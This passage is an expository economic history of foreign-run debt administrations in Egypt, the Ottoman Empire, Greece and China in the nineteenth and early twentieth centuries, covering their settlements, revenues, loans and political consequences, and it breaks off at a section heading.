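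### The inquiry and Ismail's removal

In April 1878 Ismail reluctantly appointed a commission of inquiry with access to all his finances. The Caisse's four commissioners sat on it with a British official, Charles Rivers Wilson, and an Egyptian minister, Riaz Pasha. They found that officials raised taxes on verbal orders from their superiors and taxpayers had nobody to complain to. Ismail's family had acquired about a fifth of Egypt's farmland, much of which they worked with forced labour. The commission asked him to surrender these estates and govern through responsible ministers. He agreed in August, and Wilson became finance minister in a cabinet under Nubar Pasha. A Frenchman, Ernest de Blignières, became minister of public works.

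The new ministry used the surrendered estates as security for a loan of £8.5 million from the Rothschilds. Shaw's *Egyptian finances in the nineteenth century* traces the loan through the bank's archive. Investors bought the 5 per cent bonds at 73 per cent of face value in February 1879, so the issue raised at most £6.2 million. Other creditors then turned out to hold mortgages on many of the same properties. The Rothschilds held back the proceeds until November while the courts sorted out the claims, though their London bank advanced £1.2 million to keep the government running. The British, French and Egyptian commissioners who ran the estates found no maps and no accounts. The estates often earned too little to cover the interest on the loan, and the treasury made up the difference.

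To save money, the ministry put many army officers on half pay without first paying the wages it owed them. It then called 2,000 officers to Cairo to collect part of their arrears and hand in their weapons, although 500 were already there and the garrison numbered only 2,600. On 18 February 1879 a crowd of officers dragged Nubar and Wilson from their carriages and shut them in the finance ministry. Ismail came to free them, and afterwards said he could not be responsible for public order unless Nubar left office. Nubar resigned, and the officers were paid.

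Ismail dismissed the European ministers that spring and formed an all-Egyptian government, which refused any debt settlement that involved foreign control. Under pressure from six European powers, the Sultan replaced Ismail with Ismail's son Tewfik in June 1879.

### The Law of Liquidation

Tewfik restored the Dual Control in November 1879, with Baring and de Blignières as controllers. They could investigate anything and speak in cabinet but had no vote, and Egypt could not dismiss them without their governments' consent. They recommended paying 4 per cent on the Unified Debt instead of 6. The price of its bonds rose from 51 to 56, evidently because investors preferred a lower rate that Egypt could afford.

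A new international commission drew up the final settlement, the Law of Liquidation, which Tewfik signed on 17 July 1880. The great powers had promised in advance to accept it. The law fixed the interest on the Unified Debt at 4 per cent, which saved almost £1.2 million a year on £59 million of debt. Ordinary holders of floating debt received 30 per cent of their claims in cash and the rest in Preference Stock, a loss of about 8.5 per cent at market prices. The Mixed Courts could no longer hear suits from creditors who rejected the terms.

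The law allowed the government £E4.5 million for administration out of expected revenue of about £E8.4 million. (The Egyptian pound, £E, was worth slightly more than the British one.) This left about 46 per cent of revenue for the debt, compared with 69 per cent in the earlier budget.

Peasants gained as well. In January 1880 the government abolished the poll tax and 24 petty taxes, and it timed land tax payments to suit the harvest. Each taxpayer received a written statement of what he owed. British consuls reported that village moneylenders had halved their interest rates and that land had doubled in value in some places. The consuls may have been biased, since a fellow Briton helped run the policy, but conditions had probably improved a great deal since 1878. Landowners fared worse because the government repealed the Mukabala, for which they had paid in advance, and raised the tax on estates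 that had enjoyed low rates.

### The Urabi movement and the British occupation

The army still had grievances. Turks and Circassians held most of the senior posts, while most of the officers put on half pay were Egyptian. In January 1881 a group of Egyptian colonels petitioned for the dismissal of the war minister. The government lured them to the ministry on 1 February and arrested them, but their regiments broke in and freed them. Tewfik then dismissed the minister. Ahmed Urabi, one of the colonels and a peasant's son, became the movement's leader.

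On 9 September 1881 Urabi surrounded Khedive Tewfik's palace with 2,500 men and 18 guns and demanded a new government, a parliament and a larger army. Tewfik changed his ministers and called a chamber of notables. By then Urabi had allies outside the army. Tunçer lists landowners worried about taxes and the seizure of land for debt, officials who resented the well-paid Europeans in their departments, and religious leaders opposed to Christian rule. In November Urabi assured the British controller, Auckland Colvin, that he did not want to expel Europeans and that Egypt needed them as teachers.

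The chamber then claimed the right to vote on the part of the budget not pledged to the debt. The controllers objected, since a parliament that controlled spending could undo their work. In January 1882 Britain and France declared their support for Tewfik, which made him look like their dependant. A government more favourable to the chamber took office in February, with Urabi as war minister.

British and French warships arrived off Alexandria in May. On 11 June a riot in the city killed about fifty Europeans and many Egyptians. The British admiral demanded that the Egyptians stop strengthening their forts, and on 11 July he bombarded them. The French squadron had sailed away rather than take part, and the French parliament later refused to pay for an expedition. British troops landed and defeated Urabi at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September. (Historians disagree about how far Britain acted for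 the bondholders and how far for the Suez Canal.)

### The Caisse against the British

With its army now in Egypt, Britain ended the Dual Control despite French protests. Colvin resigned as controller in January 1883 and became the Khedive's sole financial adviser the next month. The British government promised to leave once Egypt was in order. Šubrtová (2014), in *La France et l'occupation anglaise d'Égypte, 1882–1888*, counts about 66 such statements up to 1922. Baring returned in September 1883 as consul-general, a diplomatic post from which he ruled the country in practice until 1907.

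The Caisse remained because it rested on agreements with other powers and the French refused to let Britain weaken it. Egypt was close to bankruptcy again after Urabi's revolt and a war in Sudan, which made the Caisse more important. In 1885 the powers agreed to guarantee a loan, eventually £9.4 million, and Germany and Russia gained seats on the Caisse. In return, Egypt accepted a limit on its administrative spending. If revenue exceeded what the government needed for the debt and its authorised spending, half the surplus went to the Caisse, so the government had to raise £E200 to spend an extra £E100 on schools or courts.

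The Caisse had received its powers to restrain a bankrupt Khedive, but they also constrained the British occupiers. In 1896 the British sent an Egyptian army into Sudan and asked the Caisse for £E500,000 from its reserve fund. Four of the six commissioners agreed. The French and Russian commissioners objected, and the case went to the Mixed Courts, which ordered Egypt to repay the money. Britain had to lend Egypt the money instead.

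France gave up this hold on Egypt in the Anglo-French agreement of April 1904. It promised not to obstruct Britain there, and in return Britain gave it a free hand in Morocco. The Caisse lost its control over the budget but went on receiving money for the bondholders until 1940.

### Taxpayers and bondholders under Cromer

Cromer's *Modern Egypt* (1908) gives the fullest account of the financial results, though he was judging his own work. By his figures, Egypt ran a deficit or barely avoided one until 1888, then accumulated surpluses of more than £27 million from 1889 to 1906. Revenue grew from £E8.9 million in 1883 to £E15.3 million in 1906, although he had cut direct taxes by nearly £2 million a year and abolished the salt tax. Over the same period, the yearly cost of the debt fell from £4.3 million to £3.4 million, or from nearly half of revenue to little more than a fifth.

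Cromer put tax cuts ahead of schools, hospitals and courts, arguing that the poor needed relief first. He also spent heavily on irrigation, which contributed much to the increase in revenue. Foreigners in the towns escaped their fair share of tax under the Capitulations, old treaties that gave Europeans special legal rights in Ottoman lands. Cromer complained of this but could not change it alone. In 1883 the British had feared that indebted peasants would lose their land to foreign creditors. By 1907 foreigners owned about 12 per cent of the privately held farmland, and more than a million Egyptians had plots of under five acres.

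The bondholders did well too, especially those who had bought late. An investor who paid 51 for Unified bonds in 1879 earned 7.8 per cent a year even after the interest rate was cut to 4 per cent. Tunçer finds that neither the Tunisian nor the Egyptian commission restored investors' confidence at once, but the yield spreads on both countries' bonds fell markedly around the time of the occupations. Economists dispute how much of such improvements came from foreign control. According to Cromer, Egypt's credit eventually ranked behind only Britain's and France's.

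## The Ottoman Public Debt Administration, 1881–1923

The Ottoman Empire stopped paying its foreign debts in full in October 1875, six months before Egypt did. It settled with its creditors in December 1881 through the Decree of Muharrem, in which Sultan Abdülhamid II gave control of several taxes to a council chosen mainly by foreign bondholders. The council hired its own tax collectors, and by 1914 it controlled about a third of the state's revenue. The sultan issued the decree partly to avoid a commission that the European powers had recommended setting up themselves, but no foreign fleet or army installed the council.

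### Borrowing and default

The empire took its first two foreign loans in 1854 and 1855 to pay for the Crimean War against Russia. Britain and France guaranteed interest on the second and sent commissioners to check how the Ottomans spent it. Ottoman officials evaded them, according to *Increasing Ottoman Indebtedness*, a chapter of D. C. Blaisdell's history of European financial control in the empire. An 1858 loan gave the bondholders' delegates the right to direct the collection of Istanbul's customs, but the bondholders were too disorganised to use it.

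Some of the spending was absurd. The new Dolmabahçe palace was paid for with £2.8 million in promissory notes, nearly as much as the face value of the 1854 loan. When Sultan Abdülmecid asked his minister what the palace had cost, he was told 3,500 piastres, or £32, which was the cost of issuing the notes.

Lenders became harder to find. In 1874 the government sold £40 million of 5 per cent bonds at an average of 43.5 per cent of face value, so it paid 11.5 per cent a year on the money it raised. A bad harvest, floods and a revolt in the Balkans followed in 1875, when debt payments already took more than half of revenue. On 6 October the grand vizier, Mahmud Nedim Pasha, announced that the government would pay only half of the interest due. In April 1876 it stopped paying interest on every foreign loan except the guaranteed one of 1855.

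### Six years without a settlement

The creditors could not agree on what to ask for. Some loans had particular taxes pledged to them, and the investors who held those loans wanted to keep that revenue for themselves. Other loans, known as the General Debt, had no pledged taxes. *Ottoman Borrowing in the Pre-OPDA Period*, a chapter of Murat Birdal's history of the debt, quotes the reply of Guedella, who chaired a committee of General Debt holders, that the government had never paid interest on any loan from its pledged revenue and had instead used general funds or new borrowing.

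The best-protected creditors negotiated separately. Egypt owed the sultan a yearly tribute of £681,000, which secured several loans and went straight to the Bank of England. In 1877 the holders of two of these loans accepted less interest. This freed £280,623 a year of the tribute, which the Ottoman government used to back a new loan for its war with Russia. The London Stock Exchange would not list a defaulter's bonds, which made the loan expensive but did not prevent it. Investors bought the bonds at 52 per cent of face value.

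The government also borrowed from the Galata bankers, financiers named after a district of Istanbul, at up to 24 per cent interest. By November 1879 it owed them and the Imperial Ottoman Bank, an Anglo-French company that acted as the state bank, 8.8 million Ottoman lira (LT), each worth about £0.91. It let these lenders collect six taxes for ten years and keep the first LT 1.1 million each year, with the rest going to the foreign bondholders. Britain and France protested because the government had already pledged some of these taxes to foreign creditors.

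At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, which revised the peace after Russia's victory, European governments recommended an international financial commission whose members they would appoint. The Ottoman government dreaded this but was too short of money to hold out. In the war it had lost European territory that yielded about £4.75 million a year, and in 1881 the palace cooks went on strike over unpaid wages. The Ottoman Bank also had reason to want a wider settlement, because early in 1881 the government had threatened to cancel the agreement of 1879 unless the bank lent it another LT 1 million. Talks with the bondholders' representatives opened in Istanbul that September.

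### The Decree of Muharrem

Abdülhamid issued the decree on 20 December 1881, in the Islamic month of Muharrem. It covered every foreign loan except the guaranteed loan and those secured on the Egyptian tribute.

Published accounts of the debt reduction differ because they start from different totals. The larger total, £252.8 million, includes unpaid interest. Without that interest, the debt was about £191 million. The decree cut the principal to £96.8 million and added about 10 per cent for the unpaid interest, which brought the new debt to £106.4 million.

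| What is compared | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal and unpaid interest | £252.8m | £106.4m | 58% |
| Principal only | £191m | £96.8m | 49% |
| Old principal against the whole new debt | £191m | £106.4m | 44% |

The first two rows measure the old and new debt on the same basis. The third understates the loss because its figure for the new debt includes the allowance for unpaid interest, while its figure for the old debt excludes that interest. About £62 million of overdue interest became less than £10 million of new debt.

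Creditors also gave up income. The new bonds paid between 1 and 4 per cent, depending on how much the taxes brought in. On average, an investor with £100 of old 5 per cent bonds kept a claim of about £56. At 1 per cent, that claim paid £0.56 a year instead of £5. Holders of the General Debt had their claims reduced by more than average, but they gained a share in taxes that had secured other people's loans.

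The decree fixed the order in which the council spent its receipts:

1. The Galata bankers and the Ottoman Bank received LT 590,000 a year, enough to pay off their claims in 22 years.
2. Four-fifths of the remainder went to interest on the new bonds, up to 4 per cent.
3. One-fifth went to redeeming them, up to 1 per cent of the debt a year. The council redeemed the bonds in four groups, starting with the loans of 1858 and 1862, which had the best pledges, and ending with the General Debt.
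4. The treasury received whatever was left.

The new debt was LT 117 million, so 5 per cent of it was about LT 5.9 million. Including the bankers' payment, the taxes had to yield about LT 6.4 million before the treasury received anything, and they fell far short of that amount throughout the decree's first twenty years.

### The council and its staff

The council had seven members. Birdal, in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* (2010), lists two for France, one each for Germany, Austria, Italy and the Ottoman side, and one for Britain and the Netherlands together. Ecchia, in *The economic policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)* (2010), lists only one for France and assigns the seventh seat to the Ottoman Bank. Bondholders' organisations or banks chose most of the foreign members, and the Rome Chamber of Commerce chose the Italian member. The commissioners of Egypt's Caisse, by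 contrast, were official delegates of their governments. The difference was smaller in practice, since governments influenced the choice of council members and sometimes picked them.

The council ran the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, which collected the taxes and paid the bondholders. The Ottoman government could send a commissioner to meetings and inspect the books, but it could not direct the work. If the government and the council disagreed, each named two arbitrators, who could add a fifth. The government also had to supply troops to protect the Administration's offices.

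In its first year the Administration employed 5,704 people, of whom 88 were foreigners. Edgar Vincent, who represented the British, Dutch and Belgian bondholders, thought it dangerous to collect heavy taxes through foreigners and cited the Urabi revolt in Egypt as proof. Foreign staff therefore supervised and reported irregularities, while Ottoman subjects collected the taxes. The Administration paid adequate salaries on time, so its employees had less need to take bribes, and by one estimate about fifty people applied for each vacancy in Istanbul. By 1912 it had more employees than the Ottoman finance ministry.

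### The ceded revenues

The sultan gave up the salt and tobacco monopolies, the stamp duty, the tax on spirits, Istanbul's fish tax and the tithe on silk in certain districts. He also gave up payments from territories he no longer fully controlled: the tribute of Bulgaria, the revenue of Eastern Rumelia and the surplus from Cyprus. These payments were fixed or nearly so, so revenue growth had to come mainly from the taxes.

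Silk was the Administration's showpiece. Disease had ruined the silkworms of Bursa, the centre of the industry. The Administration consulted Louis Pasteur and on his advice recruited Kevork Torkomyan, an Ottoman Armenian trained in France, who taught growers to breed healthy eggs. The Administration also inspected the eggs on sale and refused licences to untrained growers. Its yearly receipts from silk rose from LT 13,219 in 1881–82 to LT 131,217 in 1907–08. But the silk tithe in the rest of the empire rose even faster, from about LT 7,000 to LT 145,000 by Birdal's figures. The new methods may have spread, but strong world demand must also have helped.

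Of the taxes the Administration collected itself, salt brought in the most money. The Administration cut prices where smuggling was worst, sold salt cheaply at railway stations and built a port on the Red Sea to export it to India. It could do little to stop smugglers landing Crimean salt on the Black Sea coast until cholera broke out in Russia's ports in 1892. The Ottoman government sent cruisers to enforce a quarantine, which also kept the smugglers out, and salt receipts in the region rose by about half within a year.

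The government could have sent those cruisers earlier, but it had little reason to pay for patrols when the bondholders would receive all the proceeds. A conversion in 1903 gave the treasury a share. The council combined the remaining groups of bonds into a single Unified Debt and accepted a fixed yearly sum for it. The treasury received 75 per cent of any surplus and the Administration received 25 per cent. In exchange, Ecchia notes, the government promised more help against smuggling.

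Over the Administration's first thirty years, receipts from salt, stamps, spirits, fish and silk together rose by 176 per cent. Total receipts under the decree, which from 1907 included a 3 per cent surcharge on imports, rose by 160 per cent. The central government's other tax revenue roughly doubled over a similar period, from LT 16 million to LT 31 million, although the empire was losing territory. The Administration compares well, even allowing for its choice of promising taxes.

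The revenues assigned by the decree made up about 13 per cent of all state revenue in 1903–04 and 17 per cent in 1911. The Administration's share of state revenue reached a third because it also collected taxes that the government pledged to later loans and to railway companies.

### The tobacco monopoly

The council did not want to run the tobacco monopoly itself, so in 1883 it leased the monopoly for thirty years to the Régie, a company owned by the Ottoman Bank, the Credit-Anstalt of Vienna and the Bleichröder bank of Berlin. Officials said a specialist company would be better at stopping fraud and smuggling. Birdal suggests that the council may also have wanted someone else to take the blame for policing tobacco, and that the lease may have rewarded the Ottoman Bank for giving up the six taxes it had held since 1879.

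The Régie paid the Administration LT 750,000 a year whether or not it made money. After that payment and a dividend to its shareholders, it divided the remaining profit in slices:

| Slice of yearly profit (LT) | Administration | Government | Régie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500,000 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 500,000 to 1 million | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| 1 to 1.5 million | 30% | 52% | 18% |
| 1.5 to 2 million | 20% | 70% | 10% |
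| Above 2 million | 15% | 75% | 10% |

The government's share rose with profits, which was meant to give it a reason to help against smugglers. But profits stayed so low that the higher rates hardly mattered. Thirty per cent of the first LT 500,000 of profit is LT 150,000, and the government received more than this only once before the First World War, in 1910–11. Until 1900 it received an average of about LT 18,000 a year.

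Farmers needed the Régie's permission to grow tobacco and could not plant it on plots smaller than half a dönüm, about 460 square metres. The company's guards recorded the crop before and after the harvest and escorted it to a warehouse. Growers could sell it for export or to the Régie, which had to buy whatever tobacco exporters did not take. The company also lent growers up to half the crop's value, interest-free. It closed the private cigarette workshops, which had numbered at least 300, and replaced them with 12 factories of its own. Many of the workshop owners moved to Egypt and built a successful export industry there.

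The number of growers fell from 226,700 in 1882–83 to 101,300 five years later. Those who remained accused the company of underweighing their tobacco and marking down its quality. Smugglers paid two or three times as much and still undercut the Régie's shop prices. In 1890 the company sold 6 million kilograms, while smugglers sold an estimated 12 to 13 million.

The Régie responded with armed guards, called kolcus, who numbered about 6,700 by 1897–98. Contemporaries blamed them for more than 20,000 deaths. Crowds attacked the company's property in several towns, and in Samsun most of the rioters were Greek tobacco growers. The guards needed village headmen and imams to witness searches, but these men hid when they saw the guards coming. Badly paid soldiers did some of the smuggling, and in 1893 the courts in Samsun dropped more than a hundred cases without examining them. The government eventually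 ordered the guards to disarm and assigned the army to suppress smuggling.

The Régie's business improved after 1899, mainly because foreign buyers, including an American tobacco trust, began paying growers more than the Régie did. Tobacco that might have gone to smugglers went abroad. The government that took power after the Young Turk revolution of 1908 also pursued smugglers more willingly. In 1912, short of money during the Balkan War, it borrowed from the Régie and had to extend the company's lease, which the government's supporters had wanted to end.

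The arrangement gained the bondholders very little. From 1884 to 1914 the Régie paid the Administration an average of LT 762,000 a year, barely more than the LT 750,076 the Administration had collected by itself in 1882–83, without a private army. Only the separate tithe on tobacco crops, which officials could now collect at the company's warehouses, grew strongly.

### New loans and railways

After 1881 the empire could borrow on far better terms. Birdal compares its foreign loans before and after the decree:

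| | Before the decree | 1881–1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Face value of loans | £228.4m | £151.0m |
| Cash the government received | £122.7m | £133.5m |
| Cash as a share of face value | 54% | 88% |
| Average yield above British government bonds | 5.7 points | 2.1 points |

The government received more cash after 1881 while promising to repay £77 million less. Investors were more confident partly because the Administration published detailed accounts and the money never passed through the treasury. Anyone who interfered with the Administration would also offend bondholders in every major creditor country. It directly supervised the security for 18 of the 25 new loans, and the government sometimes gave it another tax to collect to get a lower interest rate. The debt reduction must have helped too, since a state that owes half as much is a safer borrower regardless of who manages its debt.

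The Administration did similar work for railway companies. Under a kilometric guarantee, the government promised a company a minimum yearly income for each kilometre of track, usually between 13,000 and 18,000 francs. If the guarantee was 15,000 francs and the line earned 9,000 per kilometre, the government owed the company the remaining 6,000 per kilometre. The companies did not trust the government to pay, so it pledged the farm taxes of the districts along the line, and the Administration took charge of them.

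Economic historians disagree about whether the treasury gained from the railways. Between 1889 and 1914, farm tithes rose by 114 per cent in the districts along the Anatolian Railway and by 63 per cent in the empire as a whole. The historian Vedat Eldem calculated that the railways added about LT 2.5 million to taxes, LT 600,000 more than the government paid the Anatolian company. Others, using figures for 1893 to 1909, find that the guarantees cost more than the railways added in taxes. Ecchia agrees, and adds that the trains brought in European goods that destroyed local crafts. The council usually took the railway companies' side in disputes, and several of its members were also directors of those companies.

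### Gains and losses for the Ottoman state

Supporters of the Administration point to cheaper loans, honest accounts and growing receipts. Blaisdell considered it an example of the best European financial management, though he also called it an outpost of imperialism. The Ottoman state adopted the Administration's double-entry bookkeeping, and the Turkish Republic later built its salt, tobacco and spirits monopoly from what the Administration and the Régie left behind.

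Critics reply that better collection meant heavier taxes on poor farmers to benefit foreign investors. From 1882 to 1913 the empire paid an average of £3.7 million a year on its foreign debt and raised £1.8 million in new loans. This outflow does not prove exploitation, because any borrower that repays more than it borrows will have one. The critics have stronger evidence in the budget, where foreign debt took almost 30 per cent of government spending and the army close to 40 per cent on the eve of the First World War. Ecchia believes that easy credit reduced the pressure to reform and that only the war prevented a second default.

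The loss of sovereignty is harder to dispute. Blaisdell counted five wars and three revolutions in forty years, during which the empire never once formally tried to escape the 1881 decree. De la Boulinière, a French member of the council, explained that the powers could always revive the commission they had proposed at Berlin. The sultan agreed to the 1881 settlement, but his only choice was between two forms of foreign control, and he took the milder one.

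Still, the council did not always act as the European governments wanted. Foreigners living in the empire refused to pay its stamp duty until 1904, when the council ended their exemption. The council also complained that commercial treaties left Ottoman wine taxed at 15 per cent and imported wine at 8. The bondholders' interest in prosperous Ottoman taxpayers conflicted with European exporters' interest in an open market, and the exporters got their way on the wine duties.

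### The war and the division of the debt

The First World War put the countries represented on the council on opposite sides, with Germany and Austria as the empire's allies and Britain, France and Italy among its enemies. The Ottoman government abolished the Capitulations, which had kept its customs duties low. The empire then lost the war and most of its remaining territory outside Anatolia.

The Treaty of Lausanne, signed on 24 July 1923, divided the debt, which Ecchia puts at LT 161 million in gold, between Turkey and the other states that had taken Ottoman land. According to the text in the Qatar Digital Library, the treaty first assigned the Balkan states and the new owners of the Aegean islands a share of the loans from before 17 October 1912, when the Balkan Wars were beginning. It then divided the rest of those loans, along with the later borrowing, between Turkey and the states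 created from the empire's Asian provinces.

Each state's share of the debt depended on the revenue its territory had produced in the two financial years before the Balkan Wars. A government that took over a province supplying 5 per cent of the empire's revenue owed about 5 per cent of the yearly payments. The Debt Council had three months to calculate the shares, and each state could send delegates to check the calculations. Under the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lausanne Peace Treaty Part II Financial Clauses*, Turkey was not responsible for the other states' shares, so bondholders had to collect from many governments instead of one.

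The treaty required all the successor states, including Turkey, to pay their instalments to the council. It allowed the League of Nations to put pledged revenues under international financial bodies in the other states, but expressly not in Turkey. Two years later the Turkish parliament abolished the Régie and took over its monopoly.

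## Greece and China after lost wars: indemnities secured on foreign-supervised revenue

China lost a war to Japan in 1895, and Greece lost one to the Ottoman Empire in 1897. Each had to pay an indemnity, the sum a victor demands from a defeated state. Neither had the cash, so both borrowed abroad against taxes that foreigners collected or supervised. Greece was already in default when its war began, and the powers that brokered the peace gave its bondholders the foreign control they had failed to win by negotiation. China had not defaulted on any bonds, and its lenders used a customs service that foreigners had managed since 1854 for other reasons.

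### Greece's default and defeat

Greece settled its oldest foreign debts in 1879 and then borrowed heavily for a decade. Roberts explains in *Old Money* that some of the money paid for infrastructure, but much of it covered budget deficits. In December 1893 the government decreed that it would pay only 30 per cent of the interest on its bonds in gold and would stop redeeming them. Bondholders formed committees in London, Paris and Berlin the next month, and the committees negotiated for years without result.

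The Greco-Ottoman war of 1897 lasted about thirty days and left Ottoman troops in Thessaly, in northern Greece. According to the Foundation of the Hellenic World, the indemnity was 4 million Turkish lira, or about 95 million gold francs, and the troops would not leave until Greece paid it. Investors would not lend Greece the money while it was in default on its old bonds. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia, which had mediated the peace, could now insist on foreign supervision as a condition of a loan. Germany, where many of the bondholders lived, pressed hardest for it. None of the six powers had fought Greece, but the Ottoman occupation of Thessaly put pressure on Greece to accept their terms, as a naval blockade would have.

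Christodoulaki (2019) calculates in *The Greek public debt restructuring of 2018 through the lens of history* that Greece's public debt had by then reached nearly 230 per cent of the country's yearly output. Even a willing government could not have paid it in full.

### The law of control

Greece accepted the six powers' terms in the law of control of 1898, which set up an international financial commission in Athens with one delegate from each power. Governments appointed these delegates, whereas bondholders had chosen most members of the Ottoman council. The commission had no Greek members.

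The commission received the profits of the state monopolies on salt, petroleum, matches, playing cards, cigarette paper and emery from the island of Naxos. It also received the tobacco tax, the stamp duty and the customs duties of Piraeus, the port of Athens. A company collected these revenues under the commission's supervision. The government needed the commission's consent to change the laws on any of them except the customs duties. In its first year the commission's income equalled about 35 per cent of ordinary state revenue. Christodoulaki finds that by 1903 the assigned revenues made up about 46 per cent of all government revenue.

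The law gave each old loan a minimum rate of interest instead of restoring its original terms, and let the rate rise if the assigned revenues did well. Christodoulaki (2015), in *The Origins of Central Banking in Greece*, gives the example of the Monopoly Loan of 1887, which had promised 4 per cent. Its minimum was 43 per cent of that, so an investor with £100 of bonds could count on £1.72 a year instead of £4. The bonds did not pay the full £4 again until 1920.

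The law also divided any surplus left after the minimum payments. The first 18 per cent covered costs. The government received 40 per cent of the remainder and the creditors 60 per cent, with half of the creditors' share paid as extra interest and half used to redeem bonds. Roberts quotes a contemporary who thought the bonds had become "more like the shares of an ordinary limited liability company".

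This formula gave the Greek government some reason to help the assigned taxes grow, an incentive the Ottoman government had lacked until 1903. It also gave the creditors an interest in a stronger drachma, because Greeks paid their taxes in paper drachmas while the bondholders received gold. In 1896 a gold franc cost about 1.64 paper drachmas. If the drachma returned to its official value of one franc, the same tax receipts would buy about 64 per cent more gold, and the bondholders would receive part of the gain.

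### The guaranteed loan

Greece still needed cash to pay the Ottoman government. In March 1898 Britain, France and Russia agreed to guarantee a new Greek loan "jointly and severally", so investors could claim the whole payment from any one of the three. The Treaty Series' *Convention Between the United Kingdom, France, Greece, and Russia* caps the loan at 170 million francs, of which Greece was to raise 150 million at once. The other 20 million could cover budget deficits over the next few years, if the commission agreed. The cost could not exceed 2½ per cent, and Greece had up to sixty years to repay.

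For the first five years Greece paid only the interest, 2.5 per cent of the face value. After that it paid 3.6 per cent a year, and whatever the interest did not absorb went to redeem bonds. On 150 million francs, this came to 3.75 million a year at first and then 5.4 million. The commission controlled the proceeds as well as the repayments. Akarinohon's *Supervision of the public finances of Greece imposed by European powers* breaks the spending down:

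| Use of the loan | Million francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity to the Ottoman Empire | 93.9 | 62% |
| Short-term state debts | 31.4 | 21% |
| Budget deficit of 1897 | 22.5 | 15% |
| Cost of issuing the loan | 3.5 | 2% |

A country in default could not have borrowed at 2½ per cent by itself. Christodoulaki shows that the yield on the guaranteed bonds stayed close to that on British government bonds for the next thirty years, while other Greek bonds moved quite differently. Because investors were relying on the three guarantors, the loan's low cost is little evidence of what investors thought of the commission.

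### Withdrawing paper money

Greek governments had long covered deficits by borrowing newly printed notes from the banks. In 1898 the government owed 74 million drachmas of such notes, and another 20 million circulated as small notes of one and two drachmas. Article 30 of the law of control required the government to withdraw at least 2 million drachmas a year from 1900, until its debt in notes had fallen to 40 million. It could not borrow more printed money without the commission's consent until it had repaid the whole debt. Under Article 30, banks could still issue more notes for the "needs of trade", within the limits of their statutes.

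By the end of 1909 the drachma was again worth one gold franc. The Foundation of the Hellenic World credits the commission's restrictive policy, and Lazaretou, in *Greece*, likewise describes a long programme of tight money and falling prices that brought the currency back to par. But the withdrawals were small. The first 2 million drachmas were 1.43 per cent of the notes that banks could issue that year, so ten years at the minimum rate would have removed about 14 per cent. The price of a franc fell by 39 per cent over roughly the same period. The ban on new printing probably mattered more than the withdrawals, and Greece was also earning more foreign money from its sailors and emigrants. Greek critics of the commission complained that its monetary policy held back growth.

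In 1910 the government used the exception for trade. A new law let the National Bank, a private bank that issued most of the country's notes, print beyond its old limit if it used the notes to buy gold or foreign currency at no more than the official price. The commission did not object. Lazaretou dates Greece's return to the gold standard from this law. Christodoulaki disagrees, because noteholders had no legal right to exchange drachmas for gold until 1928. But the bank kept the drachma at par until 1919, which was what foreign investors cared about most.

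### Borrowing, war and a second default

Greece returned to private lenders in 1902 with a loan for railways and borrowed again in 1907, 1910 and 1914. Two points count against treating the commission's supervision as the sole cause. Schönhärl, in *Incasso International*, finds that bankers never believed the commission could protect them from the risks of lending to Greece, even though the country could soon borrow on normal terms. Christodoulaki argues that earlier research has neglected the debt settlement of 1898, which tied payments on the old bonds to what the assigned revenues could bear. As in the Ottoman case, debt relief probably helped restore access to credit.

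The First World War showed the limits of article 30. From 1915 the National Bank treated credits promised by foreign governments as if they were gold and printed notes against them. The largest was 850 million francs, which Britain, France and the United States offered in February 1918 to bring the Greek army fully into the war. The bank issued notes for nearly the whole amount before Greece had drawn it. The Allies had forced King Constantine out in 1917, and when he returned to the throne in 1920 they cut off the credits. Greece had received only 28 per cent of the money, but the notes stayed in circulation.

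The government continued the withdrawals that article 30 required and reached the target of 40 million in 1925. Yet the total value of notes in circulation rose more than seventeenfold between 1914 and 1928, and the drachma lost about 95 per cent of its pre-war value. The commission had policed the form of money-printing that caused trouble in the 1890s. Britain and France, both represented on the commission, had helped to create the new form.

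Germany, Austria and Russia had left the commission by 1921, so only Britain, France and Italy remained. The commission took on servicing two loans that Greece raised with the League of Nations' help in 1924 and 1928. When the American government agreed to lend Greece $12.167 million as part of a war debt settlement, it also took revenues under the commission's administration as security, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Settlement of Indebtedness of the Hellenic Republic*. But in 1929 Britain, France and Italy declined to let the commission service any new loans, according to diplomatic papers published by the Office of the Historian. They said Greece had needed the commission's help only while the currency was unstable.

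Three years later Greece defaulted again. In 1932 payments on foreign debt, public and private, would have taken 81 per cent of the country's foreign currency earnings, by the Foundation of the Hellenic World's figures. The government asked for a five-year break from redeeming its bonds and a new loan of $50 million. The League's council offered a one-year break and told it to talk to the bondholders. Greece cut its interest payments by a quarter and then suspended them. The commission still had revenue from the tobacco tax and playing cards, but it was in drachmas, and Greece lacked the foreign currency to pay creditors abroad. Roberts says the commission operated until the Second World War, while Akarinohon gives 1936 as its last year. The bondholders waited until 1964 for a settlement.

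### How foreigners came to run China's customs

Mitchener and Weidenmier's list of states that came under foreign fiscal control after a default includes Greece but rightly omits China, where foreign management of the customs began with a rebellion. In September 1853 rebels from a secret society called the Small Swords seized the Chinese city of Shanghai, and the imperial customs house there stopped working. Foreign merchants kept trading and were still obliged by treaty to pay duty. With nobody to collect it, the consuls tried taking written promises of payment instead, but this arrangement soon broke down.

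In the summer of 1854 the British, French and American consuls agreed with the local Chinese official that each of them would nominate an inspector to assess customs duties. The official got his revenue back, and honest merchants no longer had to compete with rivals who bribed the old customs staff. After its treaties of 1858, China extended the system to the other ports open to foreign trade. In 1860 Britain and France ended another war against China with an indemnity of 8 million taels each (a tael was a weight of silver, then worth about 6s 8d). Each country took a fifth of the customs revenue until China had paid.

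Robert Hart, an Ulsterman who had come to China as a British consular interpreter, became Inspector General of the Maritime Customs in 1863 and held the title until his death in 1911. He appointed and dismissed the staff, whose senior members were mostly British. But he took orders from the Chinese government, and in an 1864 circular he reminded his foreign employees that they were its paid agents. Under Hart the Customs built lighthouses, published trade statistics and founded a national postal service. Customs money paid for arsenals, shipyards and a school of foreign languages.

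Hart could not set the tariff, because the treaties held most duties to about 5 per cent of a cargo's value and China could not raise them without the foreign powers' consent. Even a well-run customs service that collected every tael due could therefore leave the government short of money.

### Who held the money

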